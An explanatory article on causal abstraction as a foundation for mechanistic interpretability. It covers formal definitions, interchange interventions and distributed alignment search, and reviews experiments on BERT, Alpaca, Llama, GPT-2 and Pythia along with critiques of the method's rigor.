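# Causal abstraction: from the philosophy of causation to the interpretability of neural networks

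## From theories of causation to a definition of causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a more detailed one. For example, the detailed model might track winds and sea temperatures across the Pacific, while the simple one might have a single variable for El Niño. The theory comes from the study of causal inference. Atticus Geiger, Thomas Icard and colleagues, mostly at Stanford University, applied it to artificial neural networks to test whether a network carries out a given algorithm. Their work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer what happens inside trained AI models.

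A neural network is a calculation done in stages called layers. Each layer consists of neurons, and each neuron produces one number, its activation. The neuron multiplies activations from the previous layer by fixed numbers called weights, adds the products and applies a simple function to the sum. A common function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative numbers into zero. The first layer holds the input and the last holds the output. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good.

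Anyone who has a neural network's weights can read every activation on every input and change any of them mid-calculation, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. Yet a full record of the arithmetic still doesn't settle which algorithm the network runs. Suppose a network correctly judges whether two pairs of shapes are alike, meaning that the shapes match in both pairs or differ in both. It may compare the shapes within each pair and then compare the two results, or it may rely on a patchwork of memorised cases, and the weights are equally unreadable either way. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) call the low-level facts about a network "known, but opaque" and ask when a readable algorithm is a faithful interpretation of those facts and when it is only a plausible story.

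### Explanation, levels and implementation

Causal abstraction draws on several older debates in philosophy and cognitive science, including one about explanation. On the interventionist view, which the philosopher James Woodward set out in 2003, explaining an event means finding what made a difference to it. A good explanation helps us work out what would have happened if things had been different and, at least in principle, gives us some control over the outcome. A falling barometer precedes a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand brings no rain, so the barometer does not explain the storm. The computer scientist Judea Pearl provided mathematics for this view with causal models, in which an intervention is a precise operation on a set of equations.

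Another debate concerns the level at which to explain a system. The neuroscientist David Marr argued in 1982 that an information-processing system must be described at more than one level. The algorithmic level, which is the sequence of steps from input to output, lies between the function the system computes and the hardware that computes it. Two sorting programs can return identical lists through completely different steps. Mechanistic interpretability aims to explain neural networks at this algorithmic level.

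Philosophers have also asked what makes it true that a physical system runs one algorithm and not another. In the 1960s, Hilary Putnam answered that there must be a mapping from the system's physical states to the states of the computation under which the transitions match. Critics, later including Putnam, replied that such loose mappings are so easy to find that almost anything would compute almost everything. David Chalmers responded in the 1990s with the stricter requirement that the system break down into parts whose causal relations mirror the structure of the computation. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) accept the general idea of this proposal and offer causal abstraction as the exact meaning of "mirror".

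Their account assumes, without a full defence, that computational explanation is a kind of causal explanation. Some philosophers, including Gualtiero Piccinini, deny this. The account also relates two mathematical models, so anyone applying it to a brain must first choose a causal model of the brain, and much can go wrong in that choice. This step takes almost no work for a neural network, because the network is already a set of equations.

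### Causal models and interventions

A causal model is a set of variables with a function for each that fixes its value from the values of others. The running example in Geiger and colleagues' paper on explanation is a circuit for the task with two pairs. It has four inputs, A1 to A4, each 0 or 1, and three "same or different" gates:

- B1 is 1 if A1 and A2 are equal, and 0 otherwise.
- B2 is 1 if A3 and A4 are equal, and 0 otherwise.
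- C is 1 if B1 and B2 are equal, and 0 otherwise.

Psychologists have long given versions of this task to animals and infants because it requires judging a relation between relations. Humans and chimpanzees can do it, but pigeons have not yet shown that they can.

Running the model means computing the value of every variable, working forward from the inputs. The result, Run(M), is the complete list of values, including intermediate ones. A hard intervention holds a variable at a chosen value, overriding the function that normally sets it. On the input 1, 0, 1, 0, the two values in each pair differ, so B1 and B2 are 0 and C is 1. If B2 is held at 1, C becomes 0, and A3 and A4 no longer affect anything downstream. In a neural network, each activation is a variable, its weights and ReLU define its function, and a hard intervention overwrites an activation during a run.

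### When two models agree

*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald et al., 2017) illustrates the need for a rule with an example from medicine. Researchers once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, and their diet experiments gave contradictory results. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL and HDL cholesterol, and according to the current consensus, LDL raises the risk of heart disease while HDL lowers it. Two diets can therefore raise total cholesterol equally and have opposite effects on the heart. Total cholesterol can be measured, but no causal model with it as the only cause can agree with the finer model, which separates LDL from HDL, about the effects of interventions.

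Their condition for agreement, in the notation of Geiger, Harding and Icard, is:

**τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))**

L is the low-level model, for instance the network, and H is the high-level model, for instance the circuit. L_i is L under an intervention i. The function τ (tau) converts a complete low-level state into a high-level state, and ω (omega) converts a low-level intervention into a high-level one. The left side of the equation is the result of intervening on the detailed system, running it and then summarising its state with τ. The right side is the result of converting the intervention with ω first and then running the simple model. Both sides must give the same state for every intervention that ω covers. With a gas, one could change the motion of each molecule and then compute temperature and pressure, or reason directly about heating the gas. If the theory of gases is good, both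 methods give the same answer, so the molecular calculation is unnecessary.

Rubenstein and colleagues stated the condition for probability distributions because most of science deals with noisy systems. For a deterministic network, it is enough to compare single runs. They also required that every high-level intervention have at least one low-level counterpart and that ω preserve order, meaning that if one intervention does everything another does and more, the same must hold of their high-level versions.

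These requirements are too weak. In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2018) construct pairs of models that satisfy the condition in both directions, although neither model is an abstraction of the other in any reasonable sense. In one pair, the first model has a variable X2 that copies X1, while the second has an X1 and an X2 with no connection. The only permitted intervention in the first model is setting X1, the only one in the second is setting both variables to the same value, and ω matches these interventions with each other. The equation then holds, even though X1 causes X2 in only one of the models. This is possible because ω can be chosen separately from τ, so Beckers and Halpern let τ determine ω. Under their definition, a low-level intervention corresponds to a high-level one only if τ maps the states permitted by the first onto exactly the states permitted by the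 second. They also require τ to reach every high-level state, so that every possibility in the simple model has a basis in the detailed one.

### Constructive and approximate abstraction

Constructive abstraction is narrower still, and is the definition that matters most for neural networks. A constructive abstraction is a high-level model formed by grouping low-level variables so that matching interventions have matching effects. Each high-level variable has its own group, the groups do not overlap, and a leftover group may hold variables that the high-level model leaves out. A map for each high-level variable takes the values of its group to values of that variable. Together these maps determine τ and ω, and the consistency condition must hold for interventions that set whole groups. For example, an election model might merge 99 voters into three blocs. Forcing one voter's choice then has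 no high-level counterpart, because it fixes only part of a bloc's total.

Beckers and Halpern expected this to be the most useful notion in practice. According to *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026), they also conjectured, roughly, that suitable groups exist if every high-level intervention has a proper low-level counterpart. If that is right, anyone who wants to intervene freely on an algorithm's variables has little choice but to accept the grouping.

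Geiger and colleagues prove in *Causal Abstraction* that any such grouping breaks down into three operations: ignoring some variables, merging others into one, and merging values that make no relevant difference. The third has a precedent in philosophy, in an example from Stephen Yablo. If a bird has learned to peck at anything red, citing a target's crimson color as the cause of a peck is misleading, because the bird would also have pecked at a scarlet target. The right variable has the values "red" and "not red".

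Exact agreement is rare outside mathematics. A model learned from Pacific wind and temperature data recovered El Niño as one of its states, but its predictions only roughly matched the detailed system. In *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) therefore measure the gap between the two routes in the consistency condition. They choose a distance between high-level states and take its largest value over all permitted interventions and background conditions. If that value is at most α, the high-level model is an approximate abstraction to within α, and it is an exact abstraction when α = 0.

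Judging an abstraction by its worst case can be unreasonably strict. One could set a room to 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but that should hardly count against a theory of room temperature. Beckers and colleagues therefore offer a variant that weights the ways of carrying out a high-level intervention by how likely they are. *Causal Abstraction* goes further and leaves the similarity score, the distribution over interventions and the summary statistic all open. An average score can be excellent even when the algorithm fails completely on a small class of interventions, so a figure for approximate abstraction means little unless one knows how those three were chosen.

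### A circuit inside a small network

The circuit of three gates is a constructive abstraction of a network small enough to check by hand. The network, from the paper by Geiger, Harding and Icard, has four inputs X1 to X4, two hidden layers of four neurons each (here H1 to H4 and K1 to K4) and one output Y. The coefficients below are its weights:

- H1 = ReLU(X1 − X2) and H2 = ReLU(X2 − X1)
- H3 = ReLU(X3 − X4) and H4 = ReLU(X4 − X3)
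- K1 = ReLU(H1 + H2 − H3 − H4) and K2 = ReLU(H3 + H4 − H1 − H2)
- K3 = ReLU(H1 + H2) and K4 = ReLU(H3 + H4)
- Y = ReLU(K1 + K2 − 0.99·K3 − 0.99·K4)

Each X goes with the corresponding A. The pair H1 and H2 forms the group for B1, and the pair H3 and H4 forms the group for B2. Y goes with C, and the K neurons drop out. B1 counts as 1 when H1 and H2 are equal, B2 works the same way, and C counts as 1 when Y is zero or less. Three inputs show the calculation:

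| X1–X4 | H1–H4 | K1–K4 | Sum before last ReLU | Y | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | −1.98 | 0 | 1 |

In the first row both pairs match, in the second only one does, and in the third neither does. The circuit gives the same values of C. The only other kind of case is the mirror image of the second row, because Y depends only on H1 + H2, which is 0 when the first pair matches and 1 when it differs, and on H3 + H4, which behaves the same way for the second pair. The check therefore covers all sixteen inputs. The minus signs in the last line are essential because with +0.99 the third row would end in 1.98, and the network would detect only the case where both pairs match. A larger version of the example in *Causal Abstraction*, with triangles,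 squares and pentagons as inputs, subtracts the same two terms.

The definition requires the network and the circuit to agree under intervention as well as on inputs and outputs, because a lookup table could achieve input-output agreement alone. In the second row, for example, overwriting H1 and H2 with zeros, as if the first pair matched, sets all the K neurons and Y to 0, and C counts as 1. Holding B1 at 1 in the circuit has the same effect.

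The network and the circuit disagree if we overwrite H1 and H2 with 5 and 5 instead. The two values are equal, so the rule gives B1 the value 1, and the circuit, whose second pair also matches, gives C = 1. In the network, K1 and K3 both become 10 and Y comes out at 0.1, which counts as C = 0. No input produces this state, because H1 and H2 cannot both be positive in an ordinary run. The example therefore needs the maps between groups and high-level variables to be partial, that is, undefined for some values. Geiger and colleagues allow this, whereas Beckers and Halpern required the maps to cover every value. The example shows that the network implements the circuit within the range of states that its inputs can produce, which is a weaker claim than agreement under every possible change to its neurons.

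### Concepts that share neurons

In this hand-built network, two neurons are dedicated to the result of each comparison. Trained networks rarely have such a clean separation. Connectionist researchers found in the 1980s that training tends to produce overlapping codes, in which one neuron contributes to several concepts and one concept depends on many neurons. Constructive abstraction relies on non-overlapping groups of neurons, so it cannot by itself separate concepts encoded this way.

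*Causal Abstraction* traces the difficulty to the kind of intervention earlier theory allowed. In one example, two neurons store a pair of binary values, x1 and x2, in mixed form. The first neuron holds roughly 0.94·x1 + 0.34·x2 and the second holds −0.34·x1 + 0.94·x2. Overwriting either neuron with a constant disturbs the record of both values. To change x1 alone, an intervention must alter both neurons while keeping what x2 contributed to each, so it must define each neuron's new function in terms of the original one.

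Geiger and colleagues therefore introduce interventions called "interventionals", which transform a mechanism instead of replacing it. An interventional takes a model's old functions and returns new ones. For example, one interventional might set the tens digit of a variable to 5 and let the original function determine the other digits, so that 472 becomes 452 and 318 becomes 358. A hard intervention is the special case in which the new function is a constant.

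Without further limits, an interventional could turn a model into any other model with the same variables, so the theory would rule out nothing. Geiger and colleagues therefore single out sets of interventionals that behave like hard interventions. Two interventionals that target different variables must give the same result in either order, and two that target the same variable must give the same result as the later one alone. Setting digits meets these conditions if each digit counts as a separate variable. Flipping a binary value does not, because a second flip restores the original value, whereas repeating a hard intervention has no further effect. Geiger and colleagues prove that any translation, meaning an invertible re-description of the activations such as a rotation, yields such a set. Hard interventions on the new variables correspond to interventionals on the old neurons, and the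 definition of constructive abstraction can then apply to the re-described network.

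## How interchange interventions and distributed alignment search test an algorithm

Constructive abstraction requires a network and an algorithm to agree under intervention, but it does not tell a researcher which values to write into the neurons. Setting H1 and H2 to 5 in the hand-built network put it in a state that no input produces, and its agreement with the circuit broke down. An interchange intervention takes its values from another run of the same network instead. The test has four steps:

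1. Run the network on a source input and record the activations of the neurons matched to one of the algorithm's variables.
2. Run the network on a base input, overwrite those neurons with the recorded activations, and let the later layers compute from there.
3. Run the algorithm on the base input while holding the variable at the value it takes on the source input.
4. Compare the two outputs.

Geiger's lecture slides, *The Emerging Causal Paradigm in Mechanistic Interpretability*, use two-digit addition as a simple illustration. The schoolbook algorithm has a variable for the carried digit, which is 1 for 17 + 25 and 0 for 30 + 47. If the algorithm computes the first sum with the carry from the second, it returns 32 instead of 42. If part of a language model stores the carry, moving that part's activations from the second sum to the first should make the model answer 32 too. Many researchers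 call this operation activation patching. In causal abstraction, an explicit algorithm predicts the result of each patch.

The hand-built ReLU network passes such a test. Take 1, 1, 0, 1 as the base and 0, 1, 0, 0 as the source, and move H1 and H2, the pair matched to B1:

| Run | H1–H4 | K1–K4 | Sum before last ReLU | Y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | different |
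| Source | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | different |
| Base with H1 and H2 from source | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | −1.98 | 0 | same |

In the circuit, B1 is 1 on the base and 0 on the source, while B2 is 0 on the base. Setting B1 to 0 on the base makes the two comparisons agree, so the circuit's answer also changes to "same". Both ordinary runs end in "different", so the swap cannot have just copied the source's answer.

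The test would fail if we matched B1 to H1 alone. H1 is 0 in both runs, so swapping it changes nothing, and the network still outputs "different" where the circuit predicts "same". A failed test therefore counts against the combination of an algorithm and an alignment, and the same algorithm may pass with a different alignment.

This network has 16 inputs, which give 256 pairs of base and source for each of B1 and B2. The larger version with three shapes has 81 inputs and 6,561 pairs per variable, and Geiger and colleagues provide code that confirms perfect agreement between network and algorithm. Trained networks rarely agree with an algorithm on every intervention, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interchange interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. IIA fixes two of the three choices that approximate abstraction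 leaves open, by scoring each intervention 1 or 0 on the output alone and averaging the scores. The researcher still chooses which inputs to pair. On a yes-or-no task with balanced answers, guessing gives an IIA of about 0.5, so an IIA of 0.6 is weak evidence.

### When a variable has no neurons of its own

Swapping whole neurons fails when each neuron holds a mixture of variables, as in the earlier example of two values stored across two neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates this with a similar network that computes "x1 and x2" for inputs of 0 or 1. Its first hidden neuron holds about 0.94·x1 − 0.34·x2, and its second about 0.34·x1 + 0.94·x2. The network outputs "true" if the sum of the two neurons exceeds 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are 1.

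Suppose the base is 0, 1 and the source is 1, 1. With x1 from the source and x2 from the base, the algorithm outputs "true". In the network, the first neuron takes its value of 0.60 from the source and the second keeps its value of 0.94 from the base. These add up to 1.54, so the network outputs "false". The source's 0.60 includes a contribution from x2, and the base's 0.94 lacks the contribution that the new x1 should have made.

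The two neurons together encode x1 and x2, but the variables don't line up with the individual neurons. If we treat the neurons' values as the coordinates of a point, rotating the axes by 20 degrees gives new coordinates that equal x1 and x2 exactly. In these coordinates the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (1, 1), and rotating back to the original axes gives neuron values of 0.60 and 1.28. Their sum is 1.88, so the network outputs "true", as the algorithm predicts.

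This change of coordinates is a translation, the invertible re-description introduced earlier. Geiger and colleagues define a network as implementing an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network after some translation. They call this relation abstraction-under-translation. Whether a network meets the definition depends on which translations are allowed, and non-linear ones cause problems. The method described next uses only rotations.

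### Learning the rotation

In a real network nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method that the 2023 paper introduced, finds one by gradient descent, the procedure of repeated small corrections that also trains neural networks. A researcher first picks a layer and decides how many dimensions each of the algorithm's variables may occupy. DAS then starts from a random rotation and repeats these steps:

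1. Run the network on a base and a source, and rotate both sets of activations.
2. Replace the chosen dimensions of the base with those of the source.
3. Rotate back and let the network finish its calculation.
4. Compare the output with the algorithm's output under the matching intervention.
5. Adjust the rotation slightly so that the two outputs move closer together.

The network's weights never change, so DAS alters the description of the network and leaves the network alone. With several variables, each can have its own source. The new activations are then:

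**h′ = R⁻¹(P₀·R·h(b) + P₁·R·h(s₁) + … + Pₖ·R·h(sₖ))**

Here h(b) stands for the activations on the base, h(s₁) to h(sₖ) for those on the sources, and R for the rotation. P₁ keeps the dimensions assigned to the first variable and sets the rest to zero, and so on up to Pₖ. P₀ keeps the dimensions assigned to no variable. The training loss, which DAS tries to make small, is a sum over combinations of base and sources:

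**Loss(R) = Σ CE(network's output after the swap, algorithm's output after the swap)**

CE is the cross-entropy. When the algorithm gives a single answer, this is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to that answer. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. Unlike IIA, which scores each output as either right or wrong, this loss changes smoothly with R, so gradient descent can be used to optimize R.

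### Equality and entailment

The first test of DAS used the task with two pairs of objects, but with a trained network instead of a hand-built one. Geiger and colleagues represented each object by a random list of numbers and trained a three-layer ReLU network until it solved the task perfectly, including on objects that were not in its training data. They then compared three algorithms that all give correct answers. One computes both comparisons, one computes only the first, and one just stores the identity of the first object until the last step.

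For the algorithm with both comparisons, a search over blocks of neurons in the first layer reached an IIA of only 0.60. DAS reached 1.00 in a layer of 16 neurons, with eight dimensions for each comparison. Adjusting the learned rotation to the nearest alignment with whole neurons lowered the score to 0.73. An algorithm that stores the first object's identity scored about 0.5, no better than guessing. These scores are the best of three runs, measured on the data used to train the rotation, so they show that a good alignment exists but not how easily DAS finds it.

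A second experiment gives a reason to be cautious about perfect scores. BERT, a language model from 2018, judged whether one sentence implies another when the two differ in a single word. For example, "in a taxi" implies "in a car", but with negation the direction reverses, so "not in a car" implies "not in a taxi". The proposed algorithm has one variable for whether there is a negation and another for whether the first word implies the second. DAS found both variables in BERT's ninth layer with an IIA of 1.00, while the nearest alignment that used whole neurons scored 0.51.

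Geiger and colleagues then trained a second rotation inside the dimensions that seemed to represent the relation between the words. It recovered the identity of the individual words with an IIA of up to 0.98, so BERT had stored the two words there and had not yet computed whether the relation held. The same check on the equality network scored about 0.5, which indicated that this network had already computed the comparison. A network can therefore have a perfect IIA for a variable when it stores the information needed to compute that variable and computes its value later.

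A flexible search might also find structure that did not come from training. Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on untrained networks with random weights, which perform the task only at chance. In small networks the IIA stayed at chance, which they take as evidence that DAS cannot build new behavior out of random structure. But the IIA rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input, so language models need the same check.

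### Price tags in Alpaca

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied DAS to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA trained to follow instructions. Each prompt gave a price range and an amount, and Alpaca had to answer yes if the amount was in the range and no otherwise. It answered correctly 85% of the time.

Ordinary DAS requires a separate run for every number of dimensions a variable might occupy. Wu and colleagues' version, Boundless DAS, learns this number along with the rotation. It begins with a soft boundary, so that a dimension can be partly swapped, and sharpens the boundary during training. They tested four algorithms and compared the learned rotation with random ones:

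| Algorithm's intermediate variables | Approximate IIA with random rotation | Best IIA with Boundless DAS |
|---|---|---|
| Is the amount above the lower limit? | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Is it above the lower limit? Is it below the upper limit? | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Midpoint of the range | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| The range as a single unit | 0.60 | 0.72 |

The first two algorithms are compatible, because the first is a coarser version of the second. The results better support an algorithm that checks each limit separately than one that calculates with the midpoint. The score of 0.90 can exceed Alpaca's own accuracy because a swap sometimes changes the model's answer from wrong to right.

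The more persuasive evidence is that the learned rotation transfers to new settings. Wu and colleagues learned a rotation with the range $5.49 to $8.49 and tested it, unchanged, with $2.51 to $5.51. The best interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was 0.94 on the first range and 0.95 on the second. Putting irrelevant text before the prompt, or asking for "True" and "False" instead of "Yes" and "No", lowered the two-limit algorithm's score only to 0.83.

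Results on a LLaMA with random weights show why transfer matters. Boundless DAS reached an IIA of up to 0.69, about what one gets by always giving the most common answer, and could even push the model towards the words "dog" and "give", but the alignment scored zero on every transfer test.

### How a language model tracks beliefs

More recent work tests algorithms with more steps. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) studies how models track what each character in a story believes. In each story, two people in a restaurant each fill an opaque container with a drink, and the model must say what one of them believes a container holds. If that character did not see the container being filled, the right answer is "unknown". The main results are for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, with further tests on a smaller and a larger model.

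A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of activations for each. Every layer updates these lists, and a mechanism called attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones. Prakash and colleagues proposed an algorithm in which the model labels each character, container and drink as first or second in order of appearance. At each drink's token, it stores the labels of the character and container that go with the drink. The algorithm then answers a question in two steps, which they call lookbacks:

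1. It uses the labels of the character and container in the question to find the matching drink's label.
2. It uses that label to fetch the drink's name.

The label works like a pointer in a computer program, which gives the location of data instead of the data itself. To test the second step, the researchers used a base story with beer first and coffee second, where the right answer was coffee. The source story reversed the order of the characters and containers and had new drinks, so its answer was tea, the first drink. They replaced the activations at the last token of the base prompt with those from the source. If that token already holds the name of the drink, the model should answer "tea". If it holds only the label "first", the model should look up the first drink in the base story and answer "beer", which is wrong for both prompts.

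The model did both, at different depths. Swaps between layers 34 and 52 consistently produced "beer", and swaps after layer 56 produced "tea" in all 80 cases. The "beer" result is much stronger evidence, because it is hard to see why a model without some record of order would give that answer. "Tea" was expected, since late in the calculation the last token must contain the answer whatever algorithm the model uses.

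To test the first step, Prakash and colleagues swapped the activations at the characters' and containers' own tokens while freezing those at the drinks' tokens. Without the freeze, the swap should change both the stored copy of the labels and the copy that the question uses, so the two would still match and the answer would stay the same. With the drinks' activations frozen, the answer switched to the other drink, as predicted, for swaps between layers 20 and 34.

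They also added sentences saying whether one character could see the other. Swapping the activations at this sentence changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the right drink only in layers 10 to 23, and swapping the activations at the question and answer worked only after layer 31. In the layers between, they had to swap both together. This fits a third lookback, in which a label at the question must match one in the sentence about who can see whom.

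Instead of using DAS, the researchers swapped either a token's whole list of activations or a selection of fixed directions within it, and learned only which directions to select. Learning a selection leaves much less room to manufacture a result than learning a whole rotation. But each experiment used 80 stories from a template, all of which the model answered correctly, and the stories had two characters, so "first" and "second" were the only possible positions.

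### What an average hides

Researchers estimate interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) from a sample of interventions, and they often look at the results before deciding whether to continue sampling. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) proposes confidence intervals that remain valid when researchers check results repeatedly and deliberately sample suspected failures. These intervals cannot show that the algorithm is right. Because IIA is an average, even its exact value may not show where the algorithm fails.

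Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, look for the inputs an algorithm fits. They draw a graph in which each input is a point and connect two inputs if swaps in both directions give the results the algorithm predicts. They then search for "buckets" of well-explained inputs, which are groups in which at least 98% of the possible connections exist, and put everything else into a remainder. Finally, they train a classifier to predict the bucket of a new input. This step matters because selecting inputs on which an algorithm succeeds is bound to raise its score on those inputs.

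Their simplest case is a small GPT-2 model trained to compute "(A and B) or C", where each letter is a comparison of two symbols. DAS seemed to find the final answer at an early point in the model, with an IIA of about 0.78. However, "A and B" was false throughout one bucket and true throughout the other. When "A and B" is false, the final answer equals C, so a part of the model that stores only C looks as if it stores the answer. If A, B and C are independent and each is true half the time, a part that stores only C should score about 0.81, so a fairly high IIA can come from the wrong variable. Li and colleagues added "A and B" to the algorithm as a separate variable and repeated the procedure, which recovered the full structure of the calculation.

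A second case, which bears on the lookback study, tested Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small Google model. The model read ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and had to say who filled a given container. The proposed algorithm found the answer by the statement's position in the list, but only 24% of input pairs passed in both directions. The algorithm worked for the first three statements and the last one but failed in the middle. On new inputs that a classifier assigned to the good bucket by position, the IIA was 90%. A classifier that used features of the model's activations raised this to 98%. The lookback study used only two characters, so every position was at one end of the list and a failure in the middle could not have appeared. The Gemma result does not refute the account of lookbacks, though, because both the model and the task were different.

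High scores within a bucket need the same scrutiny as high averages. Li and colleagues also used a variant of DAS to search Llama-3.1-8B for a representation of the language spoken in a city that could be changed without changing other facts about the city. The overall IIA was 14.3%, but it was about 98% within each of two buckets, one of mostly English-speaking cities and one of mostly Spanish-speaking cities. Swapping one English-speaking city for another should leave the answer as English, so an intervention that did nothing would also be scored as correct. Swaps between languages are the informative ones, and most of them failed.

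## How far the claims to rigor hold

In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues present their theory as "a theoretical foundation for mechanistic interpretability". They use it to define what it means for an explanation to be partly faithful and to restate about ten existing methods. The best argument for calling the theory rigorous is that an algorithm can fail the tests, because a single interchange intervention can contradict it. Critics have concentrated on algorithms that pass the tests and still misdescribe the network.

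### Swaps that activate a dormant pathway

Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds directions in a network's activations and replaces the base's value along them with the source's. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, showed that such a swap can produce the predicted output through neurons that play no part in ordinary runs. Their toy network has one input x and three hidden neurons:

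- H1 = x, but the output ignores H1.
- H2 = 0 on every input, but the output would respond if H2 changed.
- H3 = x, and the output depends on it.

The output is 0·H1 + 2·H2 + 1·H3, which always equals x, and only H3 carries the signal. With 1 as the base and 5 as the source, the activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). The intervention replaces the base's value along the direction halfway between the H1 and H2 axes with the source's value. The two runs differ along this direction because H1 differs, but moving the base along it changes H1 and H2 equally. The result is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5. An algorithm that stores x would predict this output, even though the intervention did not change H3.

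Makelov and colleagues then looked for the effect in GPT-2 Small, using prompts such as "Anna and Tom met at the station, and Tom gave the ticket to". The model should answer with the name that appears only once. Earlier research had found that GPT-2 uses the position of the repeated name to do this. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to search for a single direction that encodes that position, first in an MLP layer (a block of ordinary neurons) and then in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

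| What they swapped | Fall in preference for the right name | Answers that switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, minus the part that the next weights ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, minus the ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

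A fall of more than 100% means the model, on average, gave the wrong name a higher score than the right one. In the MLP layer, one direction had a larger effect than the whole layer that contains it, and most of that effect depended on a part of the direction that should do nothing. The direction in the residual stream also had a larger effect than the whole stream, but it kept most of that effect when the corresponding part was removed.

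Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They point out that removing the part of a direction that doesn't affect the output can also discredit a correct answer. In the toy network, H3 carries the signal, and its direction is (0, 0, 1). The component (0, −0.4, 0.8) has no effect on the output, because 2·(−0.4) + 0.8 = 0, and removing it leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). A swap along H3 changes the output from 1 to 5, as it should, but a swap along the remainder changes it only to 1.8, so by this standard H3 would be an illusion too.

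They also regard switching 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything, since GPT-2 gets 91.6% of the prompts right. The model's preference for the right name can fall a long way without changing its answer. For example, if the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference falls by about half and the model still gives the same name.

Both points are sound, but the swap along H1 and H2 still gives perfect results in the toy network while leaving the working neuron untouched. Wu and colleagues treat this as a fact about the geometry of representations, and say that one network can have several valid abstractions. Geiger is an author of both the reply and the conference version of the criticism. In the conference version, he and his co-authors keep the word "illusion" but don't reject subspace swaps in general. They support the residual-stream direction with further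 experiments on its role in the model. A learned direction needs this kind of evidence in addition to a good score.

### Any algorithm in any network

A deeper problem concerns the translations allowed before the search for an abstraction begins. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without a limit on translations, the definition excludes almost nothing. Under five assumptions, every algorithm that solves a network's task is an abstraction of the network under some translation, and passes every interchange intervention:

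1. One could list all possible inputs, even if the list never ends. This holds for texts and digital images.
2. No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activations.
3. At every layer, each possible answer has some activations that lead to it.
4. The network has room for the algorithm. Each variable can have its own neuron, in an order that fits the layers, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
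5. The network solves the task.

The proof constructs a translation that already contains the algorithm's answers. Suppose we want to find the two comparisons, B1 and B2, in some layer. Each new coordinate can take any real value, and there are far more real numbers than items on a list, so the translation can give every state that arises in the layer a different number in every coordinate. Each coordinate then works like a serial number for the whole input, which we can use to look up B1, B2 or anything else about that input.

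An interchange intervention combines a serial number from the source with serial numbers from the base. If no ordinary run produces that mixture, the translation can pair it with any unused state of the network. The proof picks a state from which the network gives the answer that the algorithm requires. For such a state to exist, the network only has to be able to produce each answer, which the third assumption guarantees. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting, and the theorem does not guarantee that anyone could learn such a translation from limited data.

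They therefore tried to learn some by replacing the rotation in DAS with a reversible neural network, which can run backwards as well as forwards, and returned to the task with two pairs of objects. With rotations, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) for the algorithm with two comparisons fell sharply in the third layer of a trained network. This drop had seemed to show where the comparisons were easiest to find. With the reversible network, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, and it exceeded 80% even on a network with random weights.

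They also tested Pythia, a family of language models, on naming the person who appears only once. Their algorithm's one variable records the order of the names. The reversible network reached an IIA of 100% on untrained models of every size, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. In the largest model, an eight-layer reversible network scored almost perfectly at every stage of training. The score for rotations rose roughly in step with the model's own accuracy, which began to improve only after about 3,000 training steps.

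The results for untrained models go beyond the theorem, because these models do not solve the task and so fail the fifth assumption. The translation probably learned to do the task itself. The learned translations worked on new test examples, so they had not simply memorized the training data, but IIA was low when the test prompts used names not seen in training. As with Alpaca, transfer to new settings is therefore much more informative than a high score alone.

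Interpretability researchers have faced this problem before with probes, which are classifiers trained to read a variable from a network's activations. A powerful probe may learn the task itself instead of revealing what the network encodes. Researchers proposed several ways to balance a probe's accuracy against its complexity, but Sutter and colleagues say the matter was never settled.

### A minimal notion of implementation

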